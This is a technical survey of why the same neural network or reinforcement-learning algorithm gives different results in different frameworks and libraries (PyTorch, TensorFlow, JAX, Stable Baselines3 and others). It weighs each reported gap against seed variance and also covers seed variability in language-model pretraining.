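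## The same model in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX

Reported accuracy gaps between PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of the same network reach 68 percentage points. Changing the seed rarely changes the accuracy of a network that trains properly by nearly that much. But the largest gaps come from settings at which one version failed to learn. Most framework comparisons also either trained each version only once or did not report how much its results varied between runs. At ordinary settings the gaps are usually below 4 points, and some large ones probably came from bugs or mismatched programs.

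### A search for the largest gap

*CrossedWires* (Zvyagin, Brettin and colleagues, 2021) presents a public collection of 1,200 pairs of image networks trained on CIFAR-10, covering three designs with 400 settings each. Each pair has a PyTorch version and a TensorFlow version of the same design, with the same learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). In 52.3% of the pairs, the two accuracies differed by at least 5 points.

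| Network | Median gap | Largest gap | Best PyTorch accuracy | Best TensorFlow accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 8.4 points | 68.1 points | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| ResNet50 | 4.2 points | 45.2 points | 69.9% | 67.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 5.6 points | 45.7 points | 76.4% | 77.1% |

Zvyagin and colleagues were looking for large gaps, so these are not typical. Their search program used the results of earlier trials to choose settings that might push the two accuracies further apart. Learning rates could range from 0.00000001 to 0.1, batches from 10 to 10,000 photographs, and training from 1 to 50 epochs. The 52.3% is therefore a poor guide to how often the frameworks differ at settings a researcher would normally use.

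In the pair with the largest gap, the TensorFlow version of VGG16 reached 78.2% accuracy and the PyTorch version 10.0%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. In the next two VGG16 pairs, PyTorch reached about 75% and TensorFlow 10%. All three gaps arose because one version failed to learn. These pairs used the Adam optimizer with learning rates 60 to 100 times the customary 0.001. When training is unreliable, seeds alone can cause similar gaps, as in Pham and colleagues' LeNet5 runs.

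Zvyagin and colleagues used seed 0 for every network. The same seed produces different random numbers in the two frameworks, and each library also used its own default method for setting the initial weights. Turning shuffling off removed one source of random variation, but the two networks in a pair still started from unrelated weights, as two runs with different seeds would. Every gap therefore includes an unknown amount of seed noise. Running a few more seeds at the most extreme settings would have shown whether the failing version always failed there.

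Some of the gaps probably come from the frameworks. For VGG16, the setting most closely tied to the gap was epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, and epsilon keeps the divisor away from zero. Epsilon is usually below a millionth, but the search tried values up to 1.

The running measure starts at zero, so it needs a correction early in training. PyTorch adds epsilon after that correction, while TensorFlow in effect adds it before. With the usual tiny epsilon, the order makes almost no difference. If epsilon is large enough to dominate the divisor, PyTorch's first weight change is about 30 times as large as TensorFlow's, and the two become similar only after a thousand steps or more. This could explain why PyTorch failed in the most extreme pair, but not why TensorFlow failed in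 the next two.

The best accuracies in each framework are much closer, differing by 0.7 to 2.8 points, and TensorFlow has the highest for two of the three designs. Two runs of Coakley and Gundersen's ResNet56 with different seeds would differ by about 0.7 points on average, so the two smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. None of these networks was well tuned, because the search was not designed to find high accuracy. ResNet50 stayed below 70% accuracy on photographs where standard networks exceed 90%.

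Settings that work well in one framework can fail in another. The most extreme VGG16 settings gave nearly the best TensorFlow accuracy in the collection, but the PyTorch version learned nothing with them. A developer who tuned the network only in TensorFlow might have chosen those settings. This is less likely with the other two designs, whose most extreme settings gave poor accuracy even in the better framework.

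### Gaps at ordinary settings

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment*, compared TensorFlow and PyTorch with CNTK and MXNet, both since discontinued. They chose settings that worked reasonably well in all four frameworks, trained each network five times in each framework, and kept the run with the highest validation accuracy. The first four networks in the table classify images, and the other three classify film reviews.

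| Network | TensorFlow | CNTK | PyTorch | MXNet | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 98.90% | 98.89% | 98.88% | 98.96% | 0.1 points |
| LeNet-5 | 99.30% | 99.30% | 99.21% | 99.27% | 0.1 points |
| ResNet-20 | 82.66% | 82.93% | 83.85% | 84.33% | 1.7 points |
| VGG-16 | 84.70% | 82.77% | 86.12% | 86.52% | 3.8 points |
| TextCNN | 89.54% | 89.98% | 89.79% | 90.40% | 0.9 points |
| LSTM | 90.11% | 90.50% | 90.56% | 89.17% | 1.4 points |
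| GRU | 90.73% | 90.92% | 91.59% | 89.80% | 1.8 points |

When training is stable, the test score of the run with the best validation accuracy out of five is about as noisy as that of a run picked at random, because runs that do unusually well on the validation set rarely do so on the test set too. Averaging the five test scores would have cut the standard deviation by more than half, and publishing all five would have shown the spread between seeds.

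The size of the gaps still gives some indication of which are real. If four frameworks were equally good, their highest and lowest scores would differ by about 2.1 standard deviations on average. For seeds alone to explain VGG-16's gap of 3.8 points, the standard deviation between seeds would have to be about 1.8 points. That is many times what Jordan measured on the same photographs, so at least part of the gap is probably real. ResNet-20's gap would require a standard deviation of 0.8 points, not far above the 0.61 points that Coakley and Gundersen measured for ResNet56. No framework was best on every network. MXNet scored highest on four networks and lowest on the LSTM and GRU.

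Two more recent comparisons, both from the University of Sarajevo, include JAX. In *Performance comparison of medical image classification systems*, Bećirović, Kurtović and colleagues (2025) trained a small residual network to recognise eight types of blood cell. On images 28 pixels wide, accuracy was 94.4% in TensorFlow, 94.9% in PyTorch and 95.7% in JAX. On images 64 pixels wide, it was 97.6% in TensorFlow, 98.2% in PyTorch and 97.9% in JAX. Bećirović and colleagues timed predictions ten times but report no repeated training.

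The largest of these gaps, 1.3 points, is 44 of the 3,421 test images. If errors were independent, the finite test set could give each score a standard deviation of up to 0.37 points, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores of three equally good models would be at most about 0.6 points, roughly half the observed gap. But the networks trained for only 20 epochs, and short training can leave real differences in quality between seeds. The order also changed at the larger image size, which suggests that the ranking may be partly due to chance.

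In *Comparative Analysis of CNN Performance in Keras, PyTorch and JAX on PathMNIST*, Nezović, Romano and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise nine types of tissue. They ran the training ten times in each framework but published only the averages.

| Framework | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras (TensorFlow) | 96.0% | 95.6% | 90% |
| PyTorch | 95.6% | 95.2% | 86.5% |
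| JAX | 77.2% | 80.1% | 76.5% |

The JAX version did badly even on its own training images, so an unlucky test set cannot explain its low score. Nezović and colleagues suggest that JAX's compiler may have caused rounding errors to build up, but a mismatch between the programs is more likely. Rounding normally moves individual runs up or down without changing the average much, so it is unlikely to have caused a 13-point drop in a ten-run average. Readers cannot rule out a mismatch from the published description, which even gives the network's final layer five outputs for nine types of tissue.

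Here too, the average without the spread across runs doesn't show whether JAX was consistently less accurate or failed occasionally, and those problems would need different remedies. If eight JAX runs had matched Keras's 90% and two had always given the most common answer, the average would have been about 76%.

The 3.5-point gap between Keras and PyTorch is harder to attribute to chance. With ten runs each, it would be within two standard errors of zero only if single runs had a standard deviation of nearly 4 points or more. That is possible, because the test set has a noticeably different mix of tissue types from the training set, and models that agree on familiar data can vary more on unfamiliar data. The two Sarajevo studies give little evidence that JAX is generally more or less accurate than the other frameworks, since it came first in one comparison and last by 10 points in the other.

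*Studying the Impact of TensorFlow and PyTorch Bindings on Machine Learning Software* (Li, Rajbahadur and Bezemer, 2024) comes closest to a proper test, although its purpose was to compare bindings, which let programmers use a framework from languages other than Python. Li et al. trained five networks with five seeds per binding and reported average accuracies. They included Python for both frameworks, so their results also allow a comparison of TensorFlow with PyTorch.

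| Network | TensorFlow, Python | PyTorch, Python | Gap between frameworks | Largest gap between bindings of one framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.0 points | 0.2 points |
| LeNet-5 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 0.0 points | 0.1 points |
| VGG-16 | 84.8% | 86.2% | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| LSTM | 83.7% | 86.5% | 2.8 points | 0.8 points |
| GRU | 85.0% | 87.9% | 2.9 points | 2.5 points |

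PyTorch's lead on the three larger networks is probably not due to chance. The LSTM and GRU gaps would be within two standard deviations of zero only if single runs had a standard deviation above 2 points. The VGG-16 gap also matches the 1.4-point gap between the same two frameworks in Guo and colleagues' results. However, Li and colleagues took their settings from that study, so both studies may have the same mismatch in settings between frameworks. Li and colleagues carefully matched settings between bindings, but they did not aim to match the two frameworks.

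Code outside a framework's numerical core can shift accuracy by more than changing the seed does. All bindings of a framework call the same core, yet VGG-16 averaged 83.8% in TensorFlow's C# binding and 85.6% in its JavaScript binding. Li and colleagues do not give standard deviations, but they report a p-value of 0.01 for a test that compares the ranks of the scores. With five runs in each group, the p-value is that low only if every run in one group scored higher than every run in the other.

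Li and colleagues traced one such problem to a bug in PyTorch's C# binding, which failed to switch dropout off during testing and changed the accuracy of trained models by up to 1 point. The bug may account for part of the GRU's 2.5-point gap. Every other binding that could load the trained models reproduced their accuracy exactly.

### How matching programs come to differ

Models with the same layers and learning rate can differ between frameworks, because each library has its own defaults for settings the programmer leaves out. The organisers of AlgoPerf, a competition for faster training algorithms, had to find these differences because entrants could use either JAX or PyTorch. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) describes four of them.

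- **Activation function.** GELU, a function that many networks apply to the signals between layers, multiplies a number x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. PyTorch calculates this exactly by default, while JAX uses an approximation. The results differ by less than 0.001.
- **Normalization constant.** Layer normalization rescales a set of signals with mean μ and variance σ² by calculating (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε). The default value of ε differs between the frameworks.
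- **Initial weights.** For a layer with n inputs, JAX draws the weights from a normal distribution with variance 1/n. PyTorch draws them evenly from the interval between −1/√n and 1/√n, which has variance 1/(3n). PyTorch's weights therefore start about 42% smaller on average. PyTorch has no built-in version of JAX's method, so the organisers had to write one.
- **Data pipeline.** Libraries can prepare and randomly alter examples in different ways. The organisers used one TensorFlow pipeline for both frameworks where they could, and wrote a PyTorch imitation of it for two ImageNet tasks.

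The first two differences are usually tiny. Like the change to a single weight in Summers and Dinneen's experiment, they can change the result of a single run, but there is little reason to expect them to shift the average. Different defaults for the scale of initial weights or for how photographs are altered could plausibly shift it. They are therefore more likely causes of a consistent gap between frameworks, which running more seeds would not remove.

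Even after this work, the same algorithm can do well on different tasks in the two frameworks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports new AlgoPerf results on nine tasks, each with a target score and a time limit. The PyTorch version of the winning algorithm reached the target on six tasks and the JAX version on five, but only three of those tasks were the same.

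Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute this to differences in speed, which fits some of the results. On one speech task, each step took more than five times as long in JAX as in PyTorch, and only the PyTorch version reached the target in time. On an image task, PyTorch was 1.7 times slower per step, and only the JAX version reached the target in time.

On the translation task, the PyTorch version reached the target in 43% of the time allowed, but the JAX version never reached it. Speed does not explain the difference, because a step took slightly less time in JAX. The cause could be a remaining mismatch between the two versions or an unlucky set of seeds, since the organisers ran only three repeats.

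Counting steps instead of seconds removes the effect of how fast each version runs. On two tasks that both versions completed with the same batch size, the number of steps differed by 4% and 13%. The choice of settings can matter far more than the framework. Moving another algorithm, Muon, from JAX to PyTorch with the same settings raised its benchmark score by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, while better settings raised it by 0.109. These figures measure training speed, so they are only indirect evidence about final accuracy.

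Accuracy can also differ between frameworks without any retraining. Guo and colleagues converted trained TensorFlow models to the other three frameworks. Most kept their accuracy, but ResNet-20 fell from 82.66% to 74.35% in CNTK. Seeds cannot explain this, because the conversion kept the weights identical. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to small numerical differences that grew from layer to layer.

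An error in the conversion seems at least as likely. The same network's accuracy also fell to 77.08% when the researchers moved it to a web version of TensorFlow, and the figure was identical in three browsers. They reported this problem to the developers, who confirmed a bug.

### A language model in two frameworks

In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) matched two implementations much more closely. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once in PyTorch and once in numbat, a framework written in the programming language Zig that shares no training code with PyTorch. Both versions trained about 10 million added weights and left the model's original weights unchanged.

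The comparison used loss on held-out text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Before training, both versions had a loss of 3.672389. Over 42 evaluations during training, the losses differed by 0.134% on average and by at most 0.316%. The final losses were 2.1668 in PyTorch and 2.1635 in numbat.

The implementations agreed only after Tran and Dang had fixed several faults. The most damaging was in the text formatting. Answers for Qwen3 should follow a particular layout, which includes an empty section for reasoning, but the numbat version used a generic one. Fixing this changed the loss by 0.15, about 50 times the average difference between the finished implementations. Fixing two arithmetic errors changed it by only 0.0003. The training loss had looked normal throughout, so a developer with only one implementation could easily have missed the formatting fault.

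Tran works at CloudKites AI Lab and Dang at Monash University's business school in Australia. They developed numbat, so they had an interest in showing that it matches PyTorch. They used only one seed and did not measure how much the loss varies between seeds in either framework. They acknowledge that without this baseline, calling 0.134% small is a matter of judgement.

The figure probably includes some ordinary variation between runs, because the two programs did not always put the same examples in the same batch. If so, the framework's contribution was even smaller. But the result comes from one small model with most of its weights frozen, and Tran and Dang did not measure the accuracy of its answers.

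### A large gap with the wrong explanation

Measuring seed variance can show that a gap is real without showing what causes it. In *Impact of GPU Uncertainty on the Training of Predictive Deep Neural Networks*, Pietrowski, Gajda and colleagues (2021) used Chainer, an older deep learning library, to train PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video. Starting from the same weights, the network reached an average error of about 0.077 on four CPUs and 0.011 on eight GPUs.

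The gap between the two kinds of hardware was too large to be seed noise. Across 12 random initializations on one GPU, the error had a standard deviation of only 0.0008, and the gap was more than 80 times that. Pietrowski and colleagues proposed that unpredictable GPU arithmetic was helping the network to learn.

They then repeated the experiment with a PyTorch version of PredNet, and the large gap disappeared. They retracted the paper and concluded that a bug in Chainer had probably caused the original result. Running more seeds in Chainer would only have made the false explanation look more certain.

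### The missing experiment

None of the comparisons between frameworks published the standard deviation between seeds within each framework, which is the figure needed to judge the gaps.

| Comparison | Training runs per framework | Largest gap between frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Zvyagin and colleagues | One at each setting | 68.1 points |
| Guo and colleagues | Five, keeping the best | 3.8 points |
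| Bećirović and colleagues | No repeats reported | 1.3 points |
| Nezović and colleagues | Ten, averaged | 13.5 points |
| Li and colleagues | Five per binding, averaged | 2.9 points |
| Tran and Dang | One | 0.3% of the loss |

A better experiment would train matched versions of several networks in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, with perhaps 20 seeds in each framework, and publish every score. It would use the same type of hardware throughout, since hardware and library versions can change results even within one framework. If the standard deviation across seeds were 0.15 points, as Jordan measured on CIFAR-10, the difference between two 20-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 points, so a 0.15-point gap between frameworks would be easy to detect.

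To match the versions, researchers would need to set every default explicitly and generate the initial weights and batches once for all three frameworks. They could then compare the outputs of the untrained networks, as Tran and Dang did, and the weights after the first few training steps. Comparing the outputs would expose a different activation function or normalization constant, and comparing the weights could expose a difference in the optimizer, such as in how Adam uses epsilon.

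Comparing the frameworks would require many seeds even if the runs shared initial weights and batches. Rounding would still differ slightly between the frameworks, and training amplifies such differences, so a single pair of matched runs could finish with different accuracies.

The same experiment should include a second set of runs that keep each library's defaults. If a gap appeared only in those runs, the defaults would be responsible. If it also appeared in the matched runs, researchers could look for bugs and for differences in how the frameworks carry out each operation.

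Training a small image network could take very little computing time. Jordan's fastest CIFAR-10 program takes 3.29 seconds per run on one GPU, so 60 runs at that speed would take less than four minutes. Most of the work would be making the PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX versions match, which took the AlgoPerf organisers substantial effort for only two frameworks.

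## The same algorithm in different reinforcement learning libraries

A reinforcement learning agent's training data depend on its own actions, whereas in supervised learning every seed draws on the same examples. Two agents with slightly different initial weights soon act differently, reach different situations and train on different experiences. An agent that by chance earns no reward early in training may learn nothing.

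Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much scores varied between runs, using 100 seeds per task. They tested PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change an agent's behaviour. On 21 simulated control tasks, the middle 90% of PPO runs covered 29% of the possible score range on average. In their supervised tests, the figure never exceeded 5%. On a task that required a simulated walker to stand, PPO runs scored from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000. About 30% of runs failed to learn to swing up a pendulum.

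In *GzDRL*, a 2026 paper on a deterministic simulator, the learning curves of five PPO runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds varied widely. *GzDRL* held everything else fixed, so the seed alone caused the variation. With this much variation, a handful of runs can reveal only a large difference between two libraries.

### An early comparison of codebases

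In 2017, Henderson and colleagues compared three codebases for TRPO by training the one-legged robot Hopper and the running robot HalfCheetah with five seeds each. They also showed that results from the same algorithm can differ so much between two groups of five seeds that they seem to come from different algorithms. The table gives the average reward and its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs.

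| TRPO codebase | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

The original code and Baselines did about equally well on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, their scores differed by 1,734 points, nearly six times the standard error of the difference, so random seeds are very unlikely to explain the gap.

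The gaps between the codebases' results reflect differences in settings as well as code. TRPO uses a value function to predict future reward, and rllab's TensorFlow version offered only a linear one, while the others used a neural network. In one plotted comparison, Henderson and colleagues also gave rllab and the original code batches of 20,000 samples, four times their default.

The benefit of a design change also seemed to depend on the codebase. Changing the activation function in the agent's network from tanh to ReLU raised the HalfCheetah score by about 1,100 points in the original code but lowered it by 50 in rllab. The rllab figure has a standard error of almost 500 points, so the change may have helped there too, but probably by less.

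### Five versions of PPO on 56 games

Many researchers have nevertheless treated implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that did so. Some compared results between experimental settings that used different implementations.

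Hundal and colleagues tested five PPO implementations on 56 Atari games. They used OpenAI Baselines, which contains the original version, and four popular libraries: Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They gave all five the same settings and trained each one five times per game. The 1,400 runs took about 10,000 hours of GPU time.

To combine games with very different point scales, they converted each run's average reward over its last 100 training episodes into a score:

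score = (agent's reward − random play) / (human's reward − random play).

A score above 1 is higher than a professional human tester's. Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines scored above 1 in 50% of their runs, but RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15%.

Hundal and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in such figures with the stratified bootstrap, which Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended for experiments with few runs on many tasks. It works as follows:

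1. For each game, draw five scores at random from an implementation's five runs, allowing repeats.
2. Combine the draws from all 56 games and calculate the measure of interest, such as the share of superhuman runs.
3. Repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval.

The method is "stratified" because each game contributes the same number of scores to every draw. The 56 games provide 280 runs per implementation, so the overall result can be fairly precise even with five runs per game.

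Hundal and colleagues also estimated how often a run of one implementation would beat a run of another on the same game. They called one implementation better only if the confidence interval excluded 50% and its upper end exceeded 75%. By this standard, each of the three strong implementations was better than both weak ones, but none of the three was better than another.

The gap between the strong and weak groups is a poor measure of how much correctly configured implementations differ. Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their repository. Judging by the scores, its agents may have played well. Tianshou matched the strong group in Pong (20.8 points) and Enduro (940), but scored only 632 in Atlantis, where even RLlib averaged 29,882.

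Atari programs commonly clip each reward to −1, 0 or 1 during training. If the Tianshou runs recorded clipped rewards, their totals would look normal in games that award one point at a time and very low in games that award hundreds at a time. RLlib's agents, by contrast, learned little, averaging −19.9 in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that they could have misconfigured RLlib.

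### Differences in individual games

The three strong implementations provide a better test, and they differed significantly in nine games. Hundal and colleagues used a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the spread between implementations with the spread between seeds. With n runs per implementation, the test calculates

F = n × (variance of the implementations' averages) / (average variance between runs of one implementation).

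If the implementations are equally good, F is usually close to 1. With three implementations and five runs of each, it exceeds 3.89 by chance 5% of the time.

The table gives four of the games. The standard deviation between seeds follows from the published averages and F.

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Standard deviation between seeds | F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
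| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 94,000 | 262.6 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 510 | 157.9 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Yars' Revenge | 22,769 | 43,312 | 26,453 | 25,000 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Assault | 4,889 | 4,868 | 4,881 | 440 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

In Atlantis, the three libraries' average scores have a standard deviation of about 679,000 points. Multiplying this by √(5/262.6) gives a standard deviation between seeds of about 94,000 points. Baselines scored over 1.1 million points more than either of the other libraries. That gap is about 12 times the standard deviation between seeds, too large to plausibly come from the choice of seeds.

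In Assault, the implementations' average scores differ by at most 21 points, while single runs typically vary by about 440. The test therefore gives no evidence of a difference, but five runs per implementation are too few to show that they are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two implementations extends about 600 points either way, or 12% of the score.

In Yars' Revenge, CleanRL's average score was almost twice that of Stable Baselines3, but scores varied so much across seeds that the result is compatible with no difference. Some of the 47 games without a significant result may therefore have real differences that five runs were too few to detect.

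Some of the nine significant results could also be false positives. Hundal and colleagues ran 56 tests at the 0.05 threshold, so about three would be significant by chance if the implementations were identical. They do not mention correcting for this. Dividing the threshold by 56, a strict correction, leaves four games with significant differences: Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull.

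### Causes in the code

The Atlantis gap came from different limits on the length of each game. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL used a version of the Atari software that stopped a game after 108,000 frames, while the version in Baselines allowed more. When Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same limit, its Atlantis average fell from 2,088,141 to 848,218, and the difference between the implementations was no longer significant (p = 0.09). The extra points may have come largely from longer games rather than better play.

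The same fix removed the significant differences in Double Dunk and Tennis. Six of the nine games still differed at the 0.05 threshold, but only Chopper Command would still differ under the strict correction. Baselines still averaged 914 points in that game, compared with more than 5,500 for the other two libraries.

Hundal and colleagues experimentally ruled out two possible causes of the discrepancies. The libraries clipped gradients (the signals that determine each weight change) in different ways, and Baselines averaged gradients over several processes. Turning off either feature did not remove the discrepancies.

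The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL suggested two more: value clipping, which limits how much an update can change the agent's predictions of future reward, and the treatment of timeouts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that no future reward remains when a game really ends, but that an agent stopped by a time limit could have earned more. If a program treats both cases as real endings, the agent learns that promising situations near the time limit are worthless.

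In a smaller pilot study, Hundal and colleagues compared five implementations of DQN, an older algorithm, on three games. DQN's network takes a stack of recent frames as input so that it can detect movement. At the start of a game, when there are too few frames to fill the stack, Stable Baselines3 repeats a frame, while Google's Dopamine library adds blank ones.

DQN agents explore by taking random actions, with a probability that falls during training. Stable Baselines3 starts lowering that probability immediately, while Dopamine starts much later. Hundal and colleagues think this could explain why the two libraries' agents learned at different speeds, but they did not report repeating the runs with matched schedules.

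### A replication with a different implementation

Implementation differences matter most when they change a study's conclusion. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) recommended settings for the algorithm DDPG after averaging five runs of each option. Hundal and colleagues later repeated three of the HalfCheetah experiments with the DDPG implementation in Stable Baselines3, also with five runs per option.

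| Setting | Best option in the 2017 study | Result with Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Layers of 400 and 300 units | Tied with two layers of 100 units |
| Reward scale | Unscaled rewards | No clear winner |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |

Two of the three conclusions changed. Hundal and colleagues call this "flipping" the outcomes, but in both cases a clear winner became a tie, and no losing option became the best. Even so, someone who adopted the recommended network size or reward scale in Stable Baselines3 might see no benefit.

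The replication is weaker evidence that the implementation caused the change. Colas and colleagues calculated that a comparison based on five DDPG runs can easily miss a real difference, and the original winners may have won partly because of lucky seeds. Hundal and colleagues compared their runs with the 2017 study's published results instead of rerunning its code with new seeds, which would have shown whether its winners were repeatable.

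Libraries that train language models by reinforcement learning have similar inconsistencies. Many use GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO that generates several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) counts five incompatible variants of GRPO in one library, TRL, so reporting only "GRPO" does not fully specify the algorithm.

The same recipe can behave differently in the libraries verl and TRL. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), verl can divide a batch of answers into smaller parts and update the model after each one, but TRL cannot. The later parts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model. As a result, a recipe that would not trigger the algorithm's limit on large changes in TRL can trigger it in verl.

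### What careful matching achieves

Versions of an algorithm written in different numerical frameworks can perform alike if their developers match them carefully. Bohlinger and Dorer (2023) presented *RL-X*, a library with versions of PPO and another algorithm, SAC, in ordinary PyTorch, compiled PyTorch and JAX. They compared all three with Stable Baselines3, using the same settings and six seeds per version. They used PPO to train a simulated football robot to run and SAC to train a simulated humanoid to walk.

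The SAC versions had very similar learning curves on both tasks, and the small differences between them were within the standard deviation between seeds. By contrast, the original TRPO code and Baselines differed by nearly four standard deviations on HalfCheetah. Switching from PyTorch to JAX evidently does not have to cause a gap that large.

With six runs per version, the test could not reliably detect smaller differences, because a real gap of one standard deviation would be only 1.7 times the standard error of the difference. Bohlinger and Dorer also judged the match from learning curves on two combinations of algorithm and task. They developed RL-X, so they had an interest in a close match.

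When researchers run a new method in one library and compare it with an older method in another, the measured difference has three parts:

measured difference = real improvement + difference between implementations + seed noise.

Adding runs reduces seed noise but not the difference between implementations, which is a fixed offset. If single runs have a standard deviation of s and two implementations have n runs each, the seed noise in the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). In Atlantis, five runs each of Baselines and CleanRL leave seed noise of about 59,000 points. With 500 runs each, it would fall to about 6,000, but the gap of 1.1 million points caused by the different time limits would remain.

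Running both methods in the same library removes this problem if the implementation affects them equally. The results for activation functions and DDPG settings suggest that it may not, so an improvement measured in one library may be larger or smaller in another. Repeating the comparison in a second library, with several seeds for each method, would test whether the improvement also appears there.

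## Whether seed variance still matters for large language models

Large language models are trained in several stages, and any of them can make two runs differ. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It is then fine-tuned on a smaller set of chosen examples and sometimes trained further with reinforcement learning. Much of the evidence about seeds comes from far smaller networks, so it may not apply to these models.

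### Pretraining with ten seeds

The 50 PolyPythias models from van der Wal and colleagues have between 14 million and 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. Each training run used about 300 billion tokens. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was broadly consistent across seeds.

Two of the 50 runs had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were the only runs whose training error suddenly jumped. The jumps are better evidence that something went wrong, because several of the 200 scores (50 runs on four tasks) would fall that far from the average by chance.

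Both outliers were among the ten largest models, the opposite of what one would expect if larger models were more stable. But this is weak evidence, because two outliers would fall in the same size group by chance nearly one time in five.

Models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa reached about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there, so longer training did not make the models' answers converge. On questions with four equally popular options, two models with a kappa of 0.5 would choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

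### Why some benchmarks are noisier

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, used eight seeds of the 410-million-weight model to find which benchmark questions vary most. They measured each question's standard deviation across seeds at ten points in training. The table gives the median question's standard deviation for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Share correct | Standard deviation across seeds | Adjusted noise |
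|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| MathQA (mathematics problems) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Part of the difference arises because a right-or-wrong score can vary most when the model is right half the time, as it was on HellaSwag. The last column adjusts for this by dividing the standard deviation by √[p(1 − p)], where p is the share correct. The adjusted value is 0 if all seeds give the same score and can't go much above 1. After the adjustment, HellaSwag is still about three times as noisy as MMLU.

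Haupt and colleagues attribute the rest to the wrong answer choices. HellaSwag's designers chose wrong answers that weaker models rated as plausible, so the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong one. On questions the model answered correctly, the median gap between the two in log-probability per character was 0.003 for HellaSwag and 0.404 for MMLU. A small change in the weights can reverse a gap of 0.003.

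The MMLU results support this explanation, because questions with smaller gaps varied more (a correlation of −0.57). HellaSwag questions show almost no such relationship (−0.08), perhaps because nearly all of their gaps are tiny.

The model did no better than guessing on MMLU, which makes the low noise there less reassuring. A model that favours the same kind of answer regardless of the question will look stable across seeds, and a more capable model might vary more.

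The number of questions also matters, so a benchmark with noisy questions does not necessarily have a noisy score. If errors on different questions are independent, a benchmark with 1,000 questions as noisy as HellaSwag's would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between seeds, close to the roughly 0.7 points for one with 100 questions that have as little noise as MMLU's.

### An improvement tested at 3 billion weights

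In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets improves a language model. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on 21 billion tokens with and without the warm-up, using three seeds for each. Each seed changed both the initialization and the data order.

| Seed | Average score without warm-up | Gain from warm-up | Change in grammar score | Change in retrieval error |
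|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | +1.9 | −0.3 | −0.073 |
| 2 | 54.0 | +1.9 | +0.1 | +0.014 |
| 3 | 54.5 | +1.7 | +0.9 | −0.040 |

Without the warm-up, the average score across ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.36. The average gain of 1.8 points is five times that. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a gain this consistent is very unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds.

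The scores probably vary less than final scores would, because each one averages six checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from the second half of training. Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran the seed check on the combination of model and data with the largest gain at this size.

Their smaller gains are less certain. At 7 billion weights, the warm-up raised the average score by 0.6 points, based on one run with it and one without. If 7-billion-weight models vary as much as the smaller ones, that gain is less than two standard deviations of the difference between two runs. The gain was positive all four times they measured it, but always on the same pair of runs.

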